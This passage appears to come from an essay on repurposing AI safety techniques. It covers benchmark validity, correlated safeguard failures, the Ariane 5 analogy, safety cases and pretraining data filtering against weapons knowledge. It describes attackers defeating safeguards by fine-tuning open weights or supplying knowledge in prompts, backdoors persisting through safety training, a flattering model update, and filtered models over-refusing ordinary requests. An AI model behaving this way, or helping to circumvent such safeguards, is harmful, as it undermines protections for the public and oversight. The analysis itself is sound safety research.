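A correlation between two scores doesn't show why they rise together. For instance, the developers with the most computing power may also do the most safety training. Ren and colleagues say that a low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good.

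Later work supports the general worry but complicates the details. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Safety benchmarks with the same label, such as refusal or bias, often ranked the models quite differently, and a shared scoring format predicted agreement better than a shared subject did. BBQ's accuracy score, often the only bias measure in recent commercial releases, behaved more like a reasoning test than other bias tests did. One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right response is that the question can't be answered, and a model may get this wrong because of prejudice or poor reasoning.

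Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that a benchmark's link to capability can depend on how it is scored. R-Judge asks models to identify unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents at work. Its headline score rose with models' general knowledge, but the share of harmless records they correctly cleared barely did. The headline score is also easy to game, since a program that always answers "unsafe" would get 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models tested. Another result is a reason for caution about all such correlations. Two safety measures seemed to trade off against each other among the first seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was +0.02 with 18 models.

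### Code, careers and credit

Researchers such as Carlini and Tramèr brought their existing expertise with them when they moved from image classifiers to chatbots. Their careers show how the expertise moved but not why, since people who have spent years breaking defences may simply be best suited to the new problem.

The explanation that researchers want credit for safety relevance is closer to conjecture. Ren and colleagues suggest that work gets labeled as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it, a company wants to look responsible, or a grant application needs the label. They give no data on how often this happens. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field's boundaries affect research priorities. That would give people a reason to want the label, but it doesn't show that they acted on it. The published motives in the seven cases are technical,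 such as the WMDP team's wish for a safeguard that survives jailbreaks.

It is easier to document why a mismatch stays hidden after a technique is applied to a new goal. The test for the original goal still gives good scores, and the comparison that would expose the mismatch may cost millions of dollars. Rando and colleagues add that companies often change their models without announcing it, so outsiders can't tell whether they are testing the same system as before.

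### The case for reuse

A technique invented for the new goal would have hidden assumptions too, and fewer people would have looked for them. Borrowing also saves computation or development work. A probe needs a tiny fraction of the computation of a separate classifier, and RLHF was already working when companies wanted harmless chatbots.

Even a flawed transfer can clarify the problem. Researchers distinguished removing examples from removing a subject largely because unlearning had been used for both. SmoothLLM's unrealistic assumption led others to measure how the success rate of attacks actually declines as characters are changed. A flawed transfer does little harm while the technique is only in a paper, but it does more once a company releases the result to the public, as OpenAI did with its flattering update.

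Some transfers worked. Differential privacy led to valid certificates for images, probes catch many requests for misuse, and the image field's practice of tailoring attacks to each defence improved jailbreak defences. In each case, researchers could check, independently of the technique, whether the new goal had been met, and they redid the work for that goal. Lecuyer and colleagues proved a new theorem about images, Google DeepMind collected labelled attacks, and Anthropic paid strangers to break its classifiers. They also made modest claims, offering a guarantee within a small radius, one safeguard among several, or protection from universal jailbreaks only.

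Deception probes and training for honesty lack such a check, at least on questions where nobody can supply the right answer. A check also only helps if someone runs it, and nobody ran sycophancy tests before OpenAI's update. The three successes were picked in hindsight, so they can't establish a rule, though they fit well with the failures.

### Whether safeguards fail together

Companies often respond to doubts about any one safeguard by using several. This helps only if the safeguards don't all fail in the same circumstances. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but still 10% if they always coincide.

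Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as early deceptive tendencies in a model or tasks that are as hard to judge as to perform. RLHF was vulnerable to five of the conditions. Training on AI feedback, and training a strong model on a weaker one's judgements, were vulnerable to the same five and one more. Dung and Mai attribute this overlap to the training process that all three share. Techniques that depart from that process shared fewer weaknesses with these three but would cost more or produce less capable systems.

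These are judgements rather than measurements, and some are shaky. Dung and Mai write that one technique, iterated amplification, may be prone to deception and collusion, but their table marks it as prone to neither. They also recommend combining debate between AI systems with methods that alter a model's internal representations, though their table shows both failing if a model generalises badly from its alignment training. They left out monitoring, so their analysis doesn't cover most of the layers that companies use against misuse.

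Experiments give some evidence that different techniques can fail together, and some that they can fail separately. Three kinds of safety training all left the backdoor in the largest sleeper-agent models. But Anthropic's probe and its text classifier made less similar mistakes than two classifiers did, probably because the probe reads activations and the classifier reads text. This suggests that coming from the same field matters less than sharing inputs, training data or conditions of use. Refusal training and unlearning come from different fields, but both can fail against someone who has the weights and retrains the model. That person can also run the model without the company's probes, classifiers or reasoning monitor.

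A weakness that several safeguards share can account for most of the total risk, even if few attacks exploit it. Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of attacks. If the misses are independent, 0.1% of attacks get past all three. Now suppose 2% of attacks exploit a weakness common to all three, and the remaining misses are independent. Each safeguard still misses 10% on its own, but about 2.05% of attacks get past all three, about twenty times as many. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would reduce this only to 2.00%. Adding one that also misses 10% of attacks, but independently of the others, would reduce it to about 0.2%.

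## How a mismatch could be found in advance

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 37 seconds after its main engine began to ignite, then broke up and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to software that had worked on Ariane 4 and identified the checks that could have caught the error.

### A number that didn't fit

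The software ran the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's orientation and movement. One part of the software aligned the sensors before launch. On Ariane 4 this part kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that the launch team could quickly restart a countdown that had stopped at the last moment. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and didn't need the feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they were reluctant to change software that worked.

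The alignment code calculated a value related to horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit one, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 4 never moved fast enough in those seconds to pass that limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as quickly, so the conversion failed and the unit shut down. Its backup ran the same software and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The rocket's main computer then read an error message as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened.

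The engineers had found seven variables that might cause this kind of error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to save computing capacity, reasoning that these variables were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The project partners also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the system's specification, so nobody tested the system against it. The full flight simulations used other software in place of the real units, partly because the engineers considered those units already qualified. The Board concluded that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 signals would have exposed the problem.

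Strictly speaking, this was not repurposing, because the goal was still to guide a rocket and only the flight path had changed. But the failure was silent in the same way. The Board recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about its input values and check them against the restrictions on the equipment's use. It also thought the specification of any mission-critical device should have to state the device's limits.

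### Replacing the terms of a guarantee

To apply the same check to a repurposed technique, researchers can write one sentence stating what the technique guaranteed in its original use. They can then replace its terms one at a time with their counterparts in the new use, checking after each replacement whether the evidence still supports the sentence.

For Ariane, the sentence might be "On an Ariane 4 flight, the horizontal value stays below 32,767." The evidence for it is Ariane 4's flight path, so changing the 4 to a 5 leaves the claim with no evidence. For unlearning, the sentence might be "Nobody can tell this model from one that never saw these ten documents", and the problem arises when "these ten documents" is replaced with "virology". By changing one term at a time, the tester can see which change broke the guarantee and therefore what to measure again.

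Writing a sentence that states what the technique was shown to do, then checking whether it still holds for the new use, takes very little effort. The check can reveal that the new use has a wider target, a stronger adversary or an easier measure of success, but only if the sentence is specific enough. "The inertial reference system works" would have seemed as true for Ariane 5 as for Ariane 4, yet the system failed on Ariane 5's first flight.

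### Marking where two settings differ

Sometimes a term changes but the old results can be corrected and used. In 2011, Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim began publishing their theory of transportability, which sets out when this is possible. The user draws a diagram of what influences what, marks each point where the two settings may differ, and checks whether the result for the new setting follows from the available data. One of their examples is applying the result of a medical trial in Los Angeles to New York, where the mix of ages is different.

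Suppose a company has tested a jailbreak filter on a service where 80% of attacks are short and 20% are long. The filter blocks 90% of the short ones and 30% of the long ones, or $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 78\%$ overall. On a second service only 30% of attacks are short. If the mix of lengths is the only relevant difference, the filter should block $0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.3 = 48\%$ there. In general,

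$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z).$$

Here $x$ is installing the filter, $y$ is a blocked attack, $z$ is the attack's length, and the star marks the second service. $do(x)$ means the company sets $x$ itself instead of just observing it.

The company can calculate the 48% without testing the filter again, because it only has to count long and short attacks on the second service. But if attackers there also know how the filter works, the 90% and 30% blocking rates may both be wrong. Reweighting them can't fix that, so the company has to test the filter again.

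The theory can therefore prevent both misplaced confidence and unnecessary tests. It helps less when the goal changes, because it assumes $y$ means the same thing in both settings. It also assumes the settings are alike wherever no difference is marked, so somebody still has to think of the difference. For example, a diagram of Ariane that left out the flight path would have implied that the reuse was safe.

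### Testing the test

When new measurements are necessary, the tester can first try the test on a sham, something that certainly hasn't achieved the goal but might look as if it had. If the goal is to remove knowledge, a sham could be a model that still knows everything but answers "C" to every question. On a four-choice quiz whose correct answers are spread evenly across the options, it scores 25%, the same as a model that knows nothing. If the sham passes, the test can't establish that the knowledge is gone. The opposite control is a reference model retrained without the data, which shows the result that a real success should produce.

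Neither control shows much about how the technique would perform against an adversary. Testing that requires adaptive evaluation, which is most useful before a company adopts the technique, while the company can still easily choose something else.

The tester should also write down beforehand which result would count as failure. Otherwise almost any improvement can pass for success.

### Safety cases and what they left behind

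A safety case sets out this kind of reasoning as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Suppose the main claim is that a model won't help an amateur make a dangerous virus, because it lacks the knowledge, and the evidence is a low quiz score. The developer has to explain why the score supports the claim. That explanation assumes that the quiz covers what an amateur would need, that users can't retrain the model, and that nobody supplies the missing knowledge. Once these assumptions are written down, a reviewer can dispute each of them.

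Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that safety cases are a borrowed technique too. The British nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965, and researchers proposing them for AI have cited their record in other industries as a reason to use them. In those industries, engineers start a safety case when development starts and update it until the system is retired. They list the hazards, try to remove or reduce each one, and record the remaining risk. AI researchers kept the name, the basic idea and often the diagrams, but mostly apply safety cases to the decision to release a finished model. They then argue that the model is safe because tests found nothing dangerous. Feakins and colleagues write that an aerospace system is safe to deploy because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not because planes don't crash in tests.

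If the parts that made safety cases effective in other industries are missing, the record of those industries is no longer a reason to use safety cases for AI. This is a fair use of the replacement method, although Feakins and colleagues argue from a reading of the literature and don't show that the missing parts would have caught a particular danger. They also acknowledge that some newer AI work discusses earlier stages of development. Even the full procedure can fail, and safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for cases that only rubber-stamp a decision.

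One of their examples of an earlier decision is to change the pretraining data so that a model learns less about weapons.

### A trial on filtered training data

Developers have long filtered training data to improve its quality and to make models less toxic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes safety filtering mainly in terms of these older uses, such as removing duplicates, sexual content and personal data, and leaves filters for individual harms to the future. Other developers already filter their data to keep dangerous knowledge out. The shift from the older uses to this one was not among the seven cases, so it can be used to test the methods.

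The original guarantee might read: "If a filter removes most of the bad pages, a model trained on the rest will give ordinary users better and less toxic text on average." Replacing its terms, and asking what else is known about the original use, leads to six predictions:

1. "Most of the bad pages" becomes "nearly every page that teaches the subject". A filter that strict will also remove a lot of harmless text.
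2. "Better text on average" becomes "no useful help with a weapon". A multiple-choice quiz will be a poor measure of this.
3. "Ordinary users" becomes "anyone who has the weights". Such people can teach the model the missing subject, but this should take longer than undoing unlearning, because the knowledge was never there.
4. "Trained on the rest" no longer covers everything the model reads. If a user puts the missing information in the prompt, the model will be able to use it.
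5. Earlier studies found that models trained on less toxic text were worse at recognising toxicity. If this carries over, a model that is ignorant of a dangerous subject will be hard to train to refuse questions about it.
6. The more capable the model, the more of the missing knowledge it will work out for itself.

### What the experiments found

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, one on unfiltered data and others on filtered versions. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on biology related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed every pretraining document that contained at least two of these terms, or 8.42% of the total. A milder version used a second classifier to keep some of these documents in the last stage of training.

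The first prediction was right about the filter but suggested a greater loss of unrelated abilities than these models showed. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98% of the material it targeted, although only 44% of what it removed was that material. Yet O'Brien and colleagues saw no decline in their models' unrelated abilities.

The researchers also found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right, with no knowledge of biology. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone. In a second test, where models rated each answer separately and couldn't compare them, the filtered models scored about as well as chance.

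To test the third prediction, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out, in 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with existing safeguards. Even ordinary training on Wikipedia text quickly disabled one of those safeguards, circuit breaking, which retrains a model to scramble its activations on harmful material. The same training had no such effect on the filtered models. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which they say isn't much training in absolute terms. They suspect that an attacker would find it harder to get good data on a truly dangerous subject than to get computing time.

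The size of filtering's advantage over unlearning depends on the filter. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and compared filtering with RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations. In a model with 1.8 billion weights, restoring the medical knowledge took 1.5 times as much text after filtering whole documents as it did after RMU, and 13 times as much after filtering only the medical tokens within documents.

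For the fourth prediction, O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, so filtering and circuit breaking complement each other. But no model they tested, including those with both defences, resisted an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also supplied the abstract.

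The fifth prediction was wrong for one kind of filtering. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model that had never seen medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it didn't start refusing ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can easily notice an unfamiliar subject, whereas toxic text uses familiar words in a toxic way.

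O'Brien and colleagues similarly suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a few documents, but not for a general tendency such as toxicity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. The fifth prediction was made by applying a result about toxicity to knowledge without checking whether the two were alike, which is the mistake the methods are meant to prevent.

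The evidence on the sixth prediction is mixed. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew. An unfiltered model could match their largest filtered model on medical text with about a seven-thousandth of the training compute. But even that largest model was tiny by current standards, and small models can't work out much by reasoning. In image generation, *No Safe Dose* (2026) found that models still produced unsafe pictures after a filter had removed all the training images it judged unsafe. The rate was 23.1% with real photographs from the web. Further training on only safe pictures raised the rate of unsafe ones, whereas the Wikipedia text in the biology experiments had no similar effect. Anthropic warns that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

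### What would have counted as failure?

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic reported that filtering had cut a model's performance on questions about weapons by 33%. Its accuracy went from 33.7% to 30.8%, and guessing would give 25%. The reduction is therefore

$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} \approx 33\%,$$

or about three percentage points. Both figures are correct, but a reader can't tell whether the filter succeeded without knowing how low the score had to go. The unfiltered model was also not far above chance to begin with.

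Chen and colleagues also found that good test results may not carry over to real training data. They compared classifiers on documents that a language model had written for the purpose, and a prompted Claude model did best. But when they added it to their filter as a second step on real training data, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained with no filter. They suspect that the real documents differed too much from the artificial ones.

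A more recent case involves a much stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. In October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI said it had reduced the model's hacking ability and planned to publish its weights. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed data related to cybersecurity from both the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures, but it still did better than Moonshot's previous model. The filtering therefore succeeded if the goal was to make any difference to hacking ability, but failed if the goal was to avoid releasing a better hacking tool than the last one.

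### Hindsight, cost and missing assumptions

Anyone making those six predictions today can look up most of the answers, so correct predictions are weaker evidence than they would be if made before the results were known. O'Brien and colleagues also thought of testing information in the prompt without a list like this. A fairer test would be to publish predictions about a technique that someone is just starting to repurpose, then count both the hits and the misses.

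The more thorough checks are also expensive. Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, said in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that public research of this kind is rare because it takes so much money and time. Companies that can afford it reveal little about their pretraining. OpenAI wrote that it had reused an existing filter for weapons-related material on the data for an open-weight model. Outsiders would need to know which tests that filter had passed, and whether any involved an attacker who could retrain the model.

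*Deep Ignorance* said in its abstract that filtered models could use dangerous information from the prompt. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (2026), O'Brien nevertheless worries that the paper was too optimistic and that companies are treating filtering as a robust solution. He thinks he should have presented the paper as an attack on filtering, with the main message that filtering prevents learning but is not enough once the weights are public.

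He also regrets a footnote's argument that a model which can search for dangerous information gives an attacker little extra help, since the attacker could do the same search himself. That was plausible in the summer of 2025, when people mostly used models as chatbots. By autumn 2026, O'Brien had AI agents running his experiments around the clock, and they helped him enormously even though he could write the code himself. The argument had assumed that models mainly contribute information. A reviewer who replaced every term in the paper's guarantee would probably have missed this in 2025, because no term covered what a model can do with information once it has it.
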